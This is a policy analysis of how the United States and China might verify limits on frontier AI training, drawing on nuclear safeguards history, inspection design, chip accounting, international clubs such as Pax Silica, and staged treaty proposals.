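A much simpler version with invented numbers shows how they can conflict. Suppose a state gains 3 if it cheats undetected and loses 1 if the inspectors catch it. With a probability of detection t, cheating does not pay as long as

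t × 1 ≥ (1 − t) × 3

so t has to be at least 0.75. Now suppose that the agreement is worth 1 to the inspecting state, but that it could break the agreement and use what it has learned to gain 2t. It will keep its word only if t is no more than 0.5. No level of access satisfies both states, although both would be better off with a working agreement.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several periods. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful arms limits of that period covered large warships, which spies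 could count without permission. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence that a state is cheating.

How much sensitive information an inspection could expose depends partly on what else is in the building and on the country. A data centre might serve paying customers in one hall and an intelligence agency in the next. Inspections reveal less new information in a state where private firms own the sites and the press already reports on them than in one where the government keeps such matters secret. Identical visits could therefore expose more about China than about the United States, and a fair exchange might require different terms for each.

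### Whether AI is too entangled to inspect

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the severity of this trade-off depends on how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used. Technologies with both features fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control.

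Their study covers 24 weapon technologies. Long-range missiles were comparatively easy to limit by the 1970s because they looked different from space rockets and had few uses. Drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons fell into the dead zone, where almost no agreements emerged. Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses and usually sits apart from other facilities. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear industry, but they did not mention any danger to the rest of their armed forces. They also saw a benefit in showing Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

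Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges" because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and because both armed forces and companies will use AI for almost everything.

This is a serious warning, but it applies better to a ban on military AI than to the two rivals' declaration rule. Under that rule, each state has to declare both military and civilian runs, so an inspector does not have to tell them apart. The study also leaves out components such as microprocessors, so its conclusion about AI applies the theory to a case its data do not cover. Large training runs can be done only at a small number of conspicuous sites, so they are more like uranium enrichment than drones. Using a finished model takes far less equipment and falls much more clearly in the dead zone.

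Secrecy remains a concern even under a declaration rule, since a large cluster may do commercial and military work in the same month. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could instead set rules for behaviour and watch for its effects. They accept that a state could then respond only after the damage was done. That might be tolerable for a limited cyberattack, but not for a system that nobody could bring back under control.

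### How much checking is enough

Even a government that understood the instruments perfectly would still have to decide how much access to demand. If 1% of the records are false, raising the chance of detecting at least one of them from 95% to 99% takes about 460 checks instead of 300. Whether the extra certainty justifies the additional checks is a judgement that can't be settled by calculation.

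According to Daley, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher concluded from the history of nuclear verification that what counts as "adequate" verification is a political judgement. Technical evidence limits the reasonable answers, because instruments have known error rates and cheating has drawbacks, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Some politicians use real uncertainty to block agreements they dislike for other reasons. The 1963 dispute over three or seven inspections a year was an argument of this kind.

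Coe and Vaynman reject an explanation based mainly on domestic politics. They argue that domestic politics becomes an obstacle only because each side refuses the access that would satisfy the other side's sceptics. But the US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, even though a worldwide network was already taking shape to detect explosions from a distance, a method that exposes few secrets. Senators also worried about keeping American warheads reliable without tests, so the vote is not conclusive, but it suggests that better access would not win over every opponent.

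Daley combines these arguments into a feedback loop, using a rule very similar to the two rivals' rule. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. The restrictions leave doubts about its compliance, and politicians in the other country cite these doubts when they demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying.

AI can speed up the loop by helping analysts extract more from the same data. Even a stream of fingerprints would show when a data centre was busy, and a rival might combine that with power use, job advertisements and publications to work out when the next model was due. The host must also consider what a rival's future systems could learn from data handed over today. In the invented example, tools that halved the value of the leaked information would cut the inspector's gain from 2t to t, and any level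 of access between 0.75 and 1 would then suit both states. If the inspector's analysts later learned to extract twice as much from the same data, the gain would return to 2t and agreement would again be impossible.

Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. The parties should be able to separate the evidence of compliance from all other information, and the host should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. It would not be enough for inspectors to promise to ignore other information they see. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of such information in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that a whole regime could do the same against a hostile state.

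The loop is a plausible account of how negotiations fail, but nobody has measured how strong it is. If each demand for access provokes a smaller restriction than the one before, the two sides will eventually settle. American and Soviet negotiators settled in 1987 by accepting highly intrusive inspections of their intermediate-range missiles. To limit the exposure, they agreed to end the inspections after a set period.

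### Whether better technology removes the trade-off

Recomputation arguably already meets Daley's requirement, because the inspector receives a yes or no for each record and never sees the model. If the inspector learns nothing else, 300 checks reveal at most 300 bits, far too little to reconstruct a model's weights.

The reply is strong for routine checks but weaker for the rest of the system. To show that the log covers every chip, a state has to reveal how many chips it has and where they are, which a rival could use to choose targets in a war. Baker and colleagues note that a similar danger did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were, so this risk may be tolerable.

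Failed checks are harder to handle because a mismatch might mean fraud, a broken cable or a software error, and a simple "no" does not show which. To find out, someone would have to look at the code, question the engineers or visit the hall, which would expose the secrets that the system was meant to protect. Technology can therefore make routine checks much less intrusive, but the trade-off between verification and secrecy remains almost unchanged in a dispute.

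The host may also fear that the sealed computer used to repeat the work contains a hidden function. But such a function could not easily send anything out if the operator controls everything that leaves the room.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement needs only some level of access that reveals enough for one side and is safe enough for the other. A tool that reduces the leak without eliminating it may therefore be enough, as halving the leak was in the example. Agreement is more likely still if the host can first test the tool on unimportant work of its own.

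### What a cautious state could accept first

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) estimates that building a system for large-scale confidential checks may take a few years of intense effort. It adds that companies are unlikely to reach the level of secrecy that states expect from arms control unless others also invest.

Physical inspection is available much sooner. Scher and Thiergart argue that access to buildings can often replace technology that does not exist yet. Inspectors could count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras to show that no chips leave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of their work says states could begin inspections almost immediately, although they would need a more detailed agreement about access than remote checks require.

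A state would probably insist on managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect the host's secrets when they are unrelated to the rule being checked. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows this. During a short-notice inspection, a host can remove confidential papers, cover equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe also restricted when and where inspectors could go.

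These precautions suit data centres well because an inspector who is counting chips does not need to see a screen. Hosts could escort inspectors, search them for electronics and turn off the displays. The inspectors could still choose which halls to enter and compare serial numbers with the declaration.

Inspectors cannot tell what chips compute by counting them, but they could restrict how the chips are used without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group but only a slow connection to everything else. A group could still run a model that answers customers' questions, because this sends little data over the slow connection. It could not easily join a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange updates.

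A rough calculation shows why. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens a second and each token took 200 bytes to send, the group would need a connection of about 51 megabytes a second. At that speed, sending one full update for a one-terabyte model would take more than five hours, while ordinary training exchanges updates every few seconds. Sending the text in a more compact form might need only a fiftieth of that capacity, which would stretch a single update to about 11 days. Newer methods of distributed training exchange updates much less often, so negotiators would have to set the limit low and revise it as those methods improved. They would also need an exception for declared training runs.

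A cautious state could first accept escorted chip counts at commercial data centres that its rival already knows about. The state can see everything the inspectors see and stop a visit that goes too far, and no foreign electronics stay in the building afterwards. Limits on connections at some of those sites could follow. Recomputation could start with ordinary customer requests, where a leak would do less harm to national security, and extend to the training of frontier models only after both sides had tried and failed to break it. Military sites would probably come last, if at all, which leaves a serious gap because a state could move a secret run to one of them.

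Rivals may not always start with light checks. In a 2026 book, the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues that political change inside a country, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. States that had relied on informal understandings then tend to choose light monitoring, while states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. The United States and China seem closer to the second group, so they might reject a few escorted visits as worthless and later accept a much more intrusive package all at once.

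Early chip counts would still be useful, because inspectors need time to build a trustworthy list of chips. Two states that had already counted the chips at their main commercial sites would have fewer left to find when a deeper agreement became possible.

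## Adding more countries

Even a perfect exchange of chip counts between the United States and China would miss the chips in other countries. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A developer who faced checks at home could still rent enough of the remaining 10% for a large training run. Both countries also depend on Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands for chips, memory and chip-making machines.

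The United States and China could agree on rules first and then admit other countries, or the United States could build a system with its allies and later try to get China to join.

### Who should join first

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that an organisation can reach deeper cooperation if it starts with the states most willing to cooperate and admits others later. Reluctant states that join at the founding help write the rules and make them weaker.

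Suppose five states would like 9, 8, 6, 3 and 1 inspections a year, and any change needs a two-thirds majority. If all five negotiate together, starting from no inspections, they stop at three a year, because the two most reluctant states block anything higher. If the three states that want the most inspections start alone, two votes are enough to set the number at eight. When the other two join, the number stays at eight, because cutting it would take four votes and only three members would want to.

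The example gives no reason for a state that wants one inspection to join a group that requires eight. It also assumes that it makes sense to start with the states that most want inspections. In AI, a group without the United States and China could agree on excellent inspections and still leave about 90% of the capacity of the largest supercomputers unchecked.

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) studied the problem of reluctant states. Every country benefits when others cut their emissions, so each is tempted to leave the cuts to others. Nordhaus modelled 15 regions and found that, without penalties for outsiders, only coalitions that cut emissions very little were stable. A large coalition became stable if its members put a uniform tariff on all imports from outsiders. A tariff of a few per cent was enough for a modest carbon price, but more demanding targets needed larger penalties.

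A club for AI verification could use access to chips in the same way. A country would join if

a + p > c

where a is the value of what members receive, p is the penalty for staying out and c is the cost of membership, including any secrets that inspectors learn. Suppose a country expects to earn $1 billion a year from a new data centre. If outsiders wait six months longer for their chips, staying out costs it about $500 million. If Huawei could deliver comparable chips after three months, staying out would cost only $250 million. Following Nordhaus's result, the prospect of chips might persuade a country to declare its data centres but not to accept a strict limit on training.

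This penalty would have less effect on China, which already faces American export controls and makes its own chips.

*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) questions whether wider membership has to mean weaker rules. It traces the supposed trade-off to an assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. If members can take on different obligations, a reluctant state can join without weakening the other members' obligations. In the example, the last state could accept one inspection a year while the founders kept eight.

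A country without large data centres might only have to report its chip imports, while one with frontier AI laboratories might have to admit inspectors. But if a country could choose lighter obligations because it was reluctant, developers would have a reason to move there. Obligations would therefore have to depend on how much compute a country hosts, and rise when it builds more.

### How nuclear safeguards spread

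Nuclear safeguards, which are checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, began as a condition of sale. President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology in December 1953, and from 1955 the United States signed agreements with dozens of countries that wanted reactors and fuel. The agreements gave American inspectors the right to check how buyers used what they bought. Buyers accepted the inspections because they had few other suppliers.

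The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 with the authority to run such inspections but had very little to inspect. In 1963 the United States and Japan agreed to hand the agency the job of checking American supplies in Japan, and similar transfers followed. The United States wanted a common standard because a rival supplier could otherwise win orders by asking for weaker checks. The Soviet Union had opposed the agency's safeguards as a tool of Western control but began to support them at about the same time, which made them much easier to strengthen.

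The agency still inspected individual facilities rather than whole countries, so a country could run an inspected reactor beside an uninspected one. The agency's first rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. It extended them to large reactors in 1964, to plants that separate plutonium in 1966 and to fuel factories in 1968. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, requiring little more than a promise of peaceful use.

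The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, closed this gap for its members. Those without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The treaty arose mainly from fear that many more countries would build the bomb, as China had in 1964. The United States and the Soviet Union shared that fear and presented identical drafts in August 1967. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it, and filled it in five months later.

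West Germany was already worried about its industrial secrets, and both it and Japan complained that their American competitors would escape inspection. The United States had already let the agency inspect a few reactors, including the Yankee power station in Massachusetts in 1964. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open all American nuclear facilities except those with direct significance for national security. The formal agreement did not take effect until 1980, and the agency has inspected only a few of the eligible sites. Because the offer excluded weapons work, other countries learned almost nothing from it about the American arsenal. The United States made the offer as a concession to fairness, and it helped to win over industrial states whose membership the treaty needed.

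The next large change came after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the agency was regularly checking the material Iraq had declared. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, a site the inspectors were already visiting. In 1992 the main nuclear exporters agreed to refuse major new sales to states without nuclear weapons unless those states accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. In May 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, under which a state declares more of its nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit places outside its declared facilities, often at 24 hours' notice. Each state decides separately whether to accept it.

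Nuclear inspections expanded because buyers wanted reactors in the 1950s, suppliers wanted equal terms in the 1960s, and both superpowers feared more nuclear states. Iraq then exposed a weakness in the inspections that governments could no longer ignore. Earlier inspections provided the methods and trained staff for each expansion, but good results alone never persuaded governments to accept more. The expansion from the first American inspections to the Additional Protocol took about forty years. AI companies replace their models within months, so an AI regime that grew only as each of these pressures arose would come far too late.

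Some of the agency's methods could transfer sooner. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of them. The agency compares three sources of information: what a state reports, what inspectors find, and other material such as news reports, scientific papers and information from other governments. A false declaration escapes detection only if it is consistent with the other two sources. Independent researchers could build a similar database of public sources for AI without anyone's permission. Krawec is much less hopeful about compulsory hardware inventories, in which data centres would list their chips and other equipment, because no central body has the authority to demand them and keep them confidential.

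### How Argentina and Brazil inspected each other

The body that receives such inventories could start with two members. Argentina and Brazil each had an uninspected uranium enrichment programme in the 1980s, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. Both refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair because it let five countries keep nuclear weapons.

Argentina and Brazil began with a joint presidential statement on nuclear policy in November 1985. Brazil's president, José Sarney, toured Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, toured Brazil's at Aramar in 1988. In November 1990 the two governments announced a common system of accounting for nuclear material. In July 1991 they signed an agreement to create the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Inspectors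 from each country check the other's sites under ABACC's authority.

Only a few months later, in December 1991, Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement that gave the IAEA access too. It took effect in 1994. The IAEA's access mattered to other countries because two governments that inspect only each other could agree to overlook each other's violations. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

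Civilian governments had replaced military rule in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and they wanted closer economic ties. Foreign suppliers were also making full safeguards a condition of nuclear trade. Mutual inspection gave the two countries a way to open their plants without first accepting a treaty they resented. Even so, in 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see its centrifuges in full, and the two sides had to negotiate a way to check the plant with parts of the machines hidden.

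The case of Argentina and Brazil is encouraging for a regime that starts between rivals, but they had much less at stake than the United States and China do. Neither had nuclear weapons, and neither was trying to stay ahead in a technology it expected to decide the balance of world power. Their experience also suggests that China might be more willing to accept checks it had designed with an equal partner than to join a system others had already built.

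### The American-led pact of November 2026

The United States has so far put more effort into organising its partners. On 15 November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The declaration is part of Pax Silica, a State Department initiative launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. The ten governments agreed to protect sensitive technologies, such as chip components and manufacturing methods, and the ports, energy networks and communications that the industry needs.

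The United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI supply-chain security and proposed five working groups, including ones on supply-chain cooperation and on security and resilience. They did not agree on a common list of controlled technologies or on binding limits on exports to China, as the Chinese news site Guancha pointed out in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Neither Taiwan, home of TSMC, nor the Netherlands, home of ASML, was among the ten. Guancha cited a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days. The Netherlands had already joined the wider Pax Silica group in June, when membership reached 24, and Taiwan had endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement.

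Pax Silica comes closest to verification in a planned pilot in Panama. The State Department has offered up to $50 million for a platform that would authenticate cargo cryptographically and compare shipping records with customs declarations, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026). As of 17 November, the outlet could not confirm that anyone had received the money or begun work.

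Such a platform could help fill the gaps in chip records, since an unexplained difference between what left a factory and what reached a buyer would give investigators a lead. But it would track chips only in transit, so it would not detect a later resale or show what the chips computed. It would also do little to show China how American companies use the chips they already have.

American officials have not presented the initiative as a way to limit AI. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads it, called it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy" in June, as quoted in IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). He also said that governments should not approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction".

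China objected immediately. On 16 November, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and said countries should not form "exclusive groupings", according to the ministry's transcript (2026). Nine days later, the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). The declaration does not name China, and Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November.

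On 16 November, the day after Singapore signed the pact, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring export licences for advanced chips sent to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. It cited a high risk that traders would divert the chips to China, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The risk may well be real, but the rule gave Singapore reason to ask what it had gained by joining. In Nordhaus's terms, a club is unattractive if members face the same penalty as outsiders.

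### What the existing bodies could verify

None of the international bodies now discussing AI could check a limit on training in both the United States and China. Some could still do part of the work:

| Body | Who takes part | What it could contribute | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | The United States and its partners, without China | Records of chip shipments | Binding rules, and checks on what chips do after delivery |
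| Network of national AI safety institutes | Government testing bodies, without China | Common methods for testing models | Power to enter a laboratory or stop a training run |
| Altman's proposed forum | Countries and companies that accept American-led certification | Access to models and markets as a reward | An agreement to create it, and independence from the United States |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN member states | Broad support for rules agreed elsewhere | Inspectors and a lasting mandate |
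| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts from all regions | A shared account of the evidence on risks | A mandate to judge whether states comply |

The safety institutes are the best placed to verify what a model can do. In 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and others founded a network of these institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. If two institutes can run the same test and get the same answer, a third country has less need to trust either of them. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which the institutes would oversee audits of models above a compute threshold and could pause development when they judged the risk unacceptable. Today's institutes have no such authority abroad, and the American institute lacks it at home too.

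On 9 November 2026 nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), promising to build on the network's work. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and Britain agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also called for immediate results on verification. The American and Chinese governments did not sign. The companies, which included Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", which leaves them wide discretion.

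A plan that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed in 2026 would have stronger incentives. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, an American-led international forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and would use access to frontier models and markets to enforce compliance. The forum would be a club in Nordhaus's sense, and a country that wanted the best American models would have good reason to join.

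Axios's comparison of the forum to the IAEA is generous. The Soviet Union sat on the IAEA's board from the beginning, so the agency did not belong to one side. A forum led by the United States could check a company in a friendly country, but China would have no reason to trust its certification of an American laboratory. Certification is also technically difficult. Britain's safety institute said in 2024 that existing tests could not provide confident assurance that a system was safe, as Scholefield and colleagues note. An early certificate could therefore show that a company had followed agreed procedures, but not that its model was harmless.

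The two UN bodies have the widest membership but no power to inspect. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Its mandate covers no meetings after that, according to participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is separate from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, has a three-year mandate. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence.

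That restraint makes the panel more useful to states that distrust each other, since its findings do not commit anyone to a policy. It could give negotiators an agreed account of which capabilities are dangerous and how reliable the available tests are. The panel should not carry out inspections itself, because a government that disliked a result would then have a reason to attack its scientific findings as well.

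An agency like ABACC could fill the largest gap. The United States and China could create a small joint office that holds confidential chip inventories and sends mixed teams to check them, and they could design it so that other countries could join. The office would not need approval from the whole UN, and the safety institutes could supply it with tests.

### A bloc or a deal between two powers

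From about 1950, early in the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to coordinate restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc. CoCom never admitted the Soviet Union, and it closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Russia then joined its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

Unlike CoCom, the Nuclear Suppliers Group included the Soviet Union from the start. When it began meeting in 1975, its seven members were the Soviet Union, the United States and five American allies. The group aimed to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, a goal both superpowers shared, whereas CoCom aimed to hold the Soviet Union back. A group of countries can bring in a rival if it protects something the rival also values, but is unlikely to if the group is directed against that rival.

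On that test, Pax Silica looks more like CoCom. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes American chip policy as an attempt to keep an 18-month lead over China. If China joined, it would be helping to preserve its own disadvantage. China is also building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it has proposed to base in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. If each side developed its own tests and rules for recording chips, negotiators would later have to reconcile them before they could compare the two sides' results or records.

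A club of allies still has practical advantages. Its members could test inspections now, without waiting for China, and fix any problems they found. They could also agree to inspect American companies, which would give China evidence it lacks today. Their work would contribute more to a later agreement if they published their methods and offered China membership on equal terms.

A deal between the United States and China would cover about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers from the start, but other countries might see it as two powers dividing the technology between them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty faced a similar objection. France and China did not join until 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel never have. The treaty offered other states help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise to pursue disarmament, but many members still complain that the nuclear powers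 have not kept that promise.

Governments would probably make similar complaints about AI. In the consultations before the Global Dialogue, governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. If the two leading countries banned large training runs after finishing their own, many governments would see the ban as a way to keep them behind. Third countries that refused to cooperate could host the runs the deal was meant to prevent.

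Nearly every country eventually joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite its unequal rules, while CoCom never gained its main rival as a member. Unequal rules can be improved later, as the American offer to accept inspections showed, but a club of allies cannot verify China's compliance without China's consent. For a limit on frontier training, the better evidence therefore favours starting with the United States and China, as the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would. The two countries would need to show early on that others could influence the rules, and would do well to apply the strictest rules to their own laboratories.

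The choice is less sharp for work that comes before a limit. Japan and Britain signed both the Paris and San Francisco declarations. While the two rivals negotiate, Japan and Britain could develop common tests with the companies and governments in the Paris group, and chip records with those in the San Francisco group. Either rival would find it harder to dismiss a method as the other's invention if several countries had already used it.

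### What would persuade other countries to join

A country that buys AI chips would want a reliable supply, so it would probably accept a count of its imported chips if the seller promised quicker licences in return and kept the promise. Singapore's experience gives other buyers a reason to ask for that promise in writing. The Elcano Royal Institute distinguishes allies, which help to build the American system and become interdependent with it, from clients, which can buy chips and services only on transactional terms. Clients might cooperate while they kept receiving chips, but would have less reason to continue once another supplier offered similar ones.

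A middle power would also gain information. Few countries have their own fleet of imaging satellites or can trace the world's chip sales, so most would learn more from a shared inspection agency than they could on their own. They would be more likely to trust its findings if their own nationals worked as inspectors. A middle power might give up some secrecy about its own data centres in exchange for evidence about the far larger ones in the United States and China, which could affect it much more.

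Influence over the rules would matter too. France has called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report that Tao (2026) cites in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article in China's state-run Global Times. The European Commission has said the initiative's founding declaration is not legally binding. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean mentions complaints that the group centres on the United States and leaves out Canada and Mexico. A vote on which technologies to control would address the European complaint better than an invitation to another summit.

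Countries that make chips and chip equipment risk losing sales. If the Netherlands restricted sales of ASML's machines while a competitor elsewhere kept selling, the Netherlands would lose money without slowing anyone down. A supplier country would therefore want every other supplier to accept the same duties at the same time, which is also why the United States moved its nuclear inspections to an international agency in the 1960s. The supplier country might also ask for compensation, or for a promise that buyers who passed inspection could keep buying. That promise would give China a reason to accept inspections.

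South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan have considerable bargaining power because their factory records are the best evidence of how many chips exist. They could offer these records to a joint agency on condition that it inspected both American and Chinese data centres. One government would find it hard to make that demand alone, since the United States or China could punish it, but several might be able to make it together.

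Taiwan would be the hardest to include, because China would not accept it as a member state. Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent. Taiwan lost its place in the IAEA in the early 1970s, when the agency recognised Beijing as China's only government, but the agency still inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under arrangements that involve the United States. An AI verification agency could likewise collect TSMC's production records without deciding whether Taiwan is a state.

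## Staged plans, the conditions for moving on, and how regimes go backwards

A verification regime could add incident warnings, declarations, inspections and new members in many orders. Since 2025, several groups have published plans that propose a specific order. Most describe each stage in detail, but few explain why two rivals that had finished one stage would go on to the next.

### Six stages towards a ban

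In 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that would halt work towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) until the world could build it safely. An appendix sets out one of the fullest sequences of stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems, healthcare networks or elections. Both countries begin tracking chips and AI research, declaring a limited part of what they find, and researching verification.

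The second stage adds secure channels between senior officials, and the two governments begin exchanging confidential annual reports. The reports cover the purpose, capabilities and hardware of the most consequential AI systems, and the location and capacity of data centres, but leave out model weights and algorithms. Each government also notifies the other before it trains or deploys a model above an agreed size. Other countries can start to disclose information voluntarily in the same format.

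In the third stage, the United States and China negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used. The treaty takes effect in the fourth. In the fifth, the world works out how to build superintelligence safely, before building it in the sixth.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These limits are low enough that the ban would have covered the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

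Sixteen H100s, the largest group that could stay outside, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only 18 days to reach 10²². The limit on cluster size therefore supports the ban well, but someone could do a smaller run without the required approval and without exceeding that limit.

By December 2026 the United States and China had taken some of these steps out of order. They had agreed on an incident channel, which belongs to the second stage, without announcing any of the chip declarations in the first. The appendix does not explain what would take them to the third stage, where they negotiate a ban on training models as large as those their companies already sell. In the first two stages they give up little except information.

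### Plans that begin with an alarm

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes a deal that begins in a crisis. The project presents its scenario, "Plan A", as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains how the deal comes about. In the late 2020s, a series of alarming advances convinces the US government that it will have no control over AI as long as the race with China continues. The president proposes joint rules. China accepts because it has similar worries and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement.

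In *A short summary of AI 2040*, each country then publicly declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops new training. The pause probably relies on checking that chips run only finished models. After long negotiations, training resumes on condition that frontier companies publish their algorithms. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centres that both can audit. They set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together until the mid-2030s, when they hold it at the level of the best human experts so they can work on safety.

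The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. If China had the equivalent of two million H100s, the missing 1.5% would equal 30,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 96 days. A hidden project could therefore train a model as large as some recent frontier models. Plan A tolerates this because the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project with such a small share of the world's compute would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. But *Additional research for Plan A* says that the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

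They also think the deal could collapse. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explained the danger on the 80,000 Hours Podcast (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The world would keep building data centres during the deal, so a race that resumed after it collapsed would start with perhaps ten or a hundred times more compute. In the scenario, China therefore builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal fails, each side will destroy its computers there before its rival can seize them. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if that destruction is reliable.

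Kokotajlo gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match those rules. Lifland and colleagues proposed the same order in August.

Two more plans start with an alarm. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) explains why one country gains little by slowing down alone, then surveys the available checks and combines them in a short scenario. The scenario begins after a warning shot, an AI incident that frightens governments while they can still act. *The scramble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a US president who suddenly becomes extremely worried about superintelligence and whose officials have no plan ready. The officials would need an interim deal quickly and could then work on a durable one.

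| Plan | First mover | First check | What starts the next stage | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China together | Limited declarations about chips and research | Not specified | Superintelligence, once the world can build it safely |
| AI Futures Project | A US president, who proposes a deal to China | Public declarations of compute, then a pause in training | Alarm starts the deal; negotiators settle the rest | Superintelligence in 2040 |
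| Lifland and colleagues | The US government, at home | Auditors check how companies divide their compute | Better preparation, and China's willingness to match | International pacing |
| josefely | The United States and China | A combination of unilateral and bilateral methods | A warning shot starts the process | A slowdown both can verify |
| *The scramble* | A US president | Whatever an interim deal can use at once | The president's alarm, then the time an interim deal buys | A durable deal |

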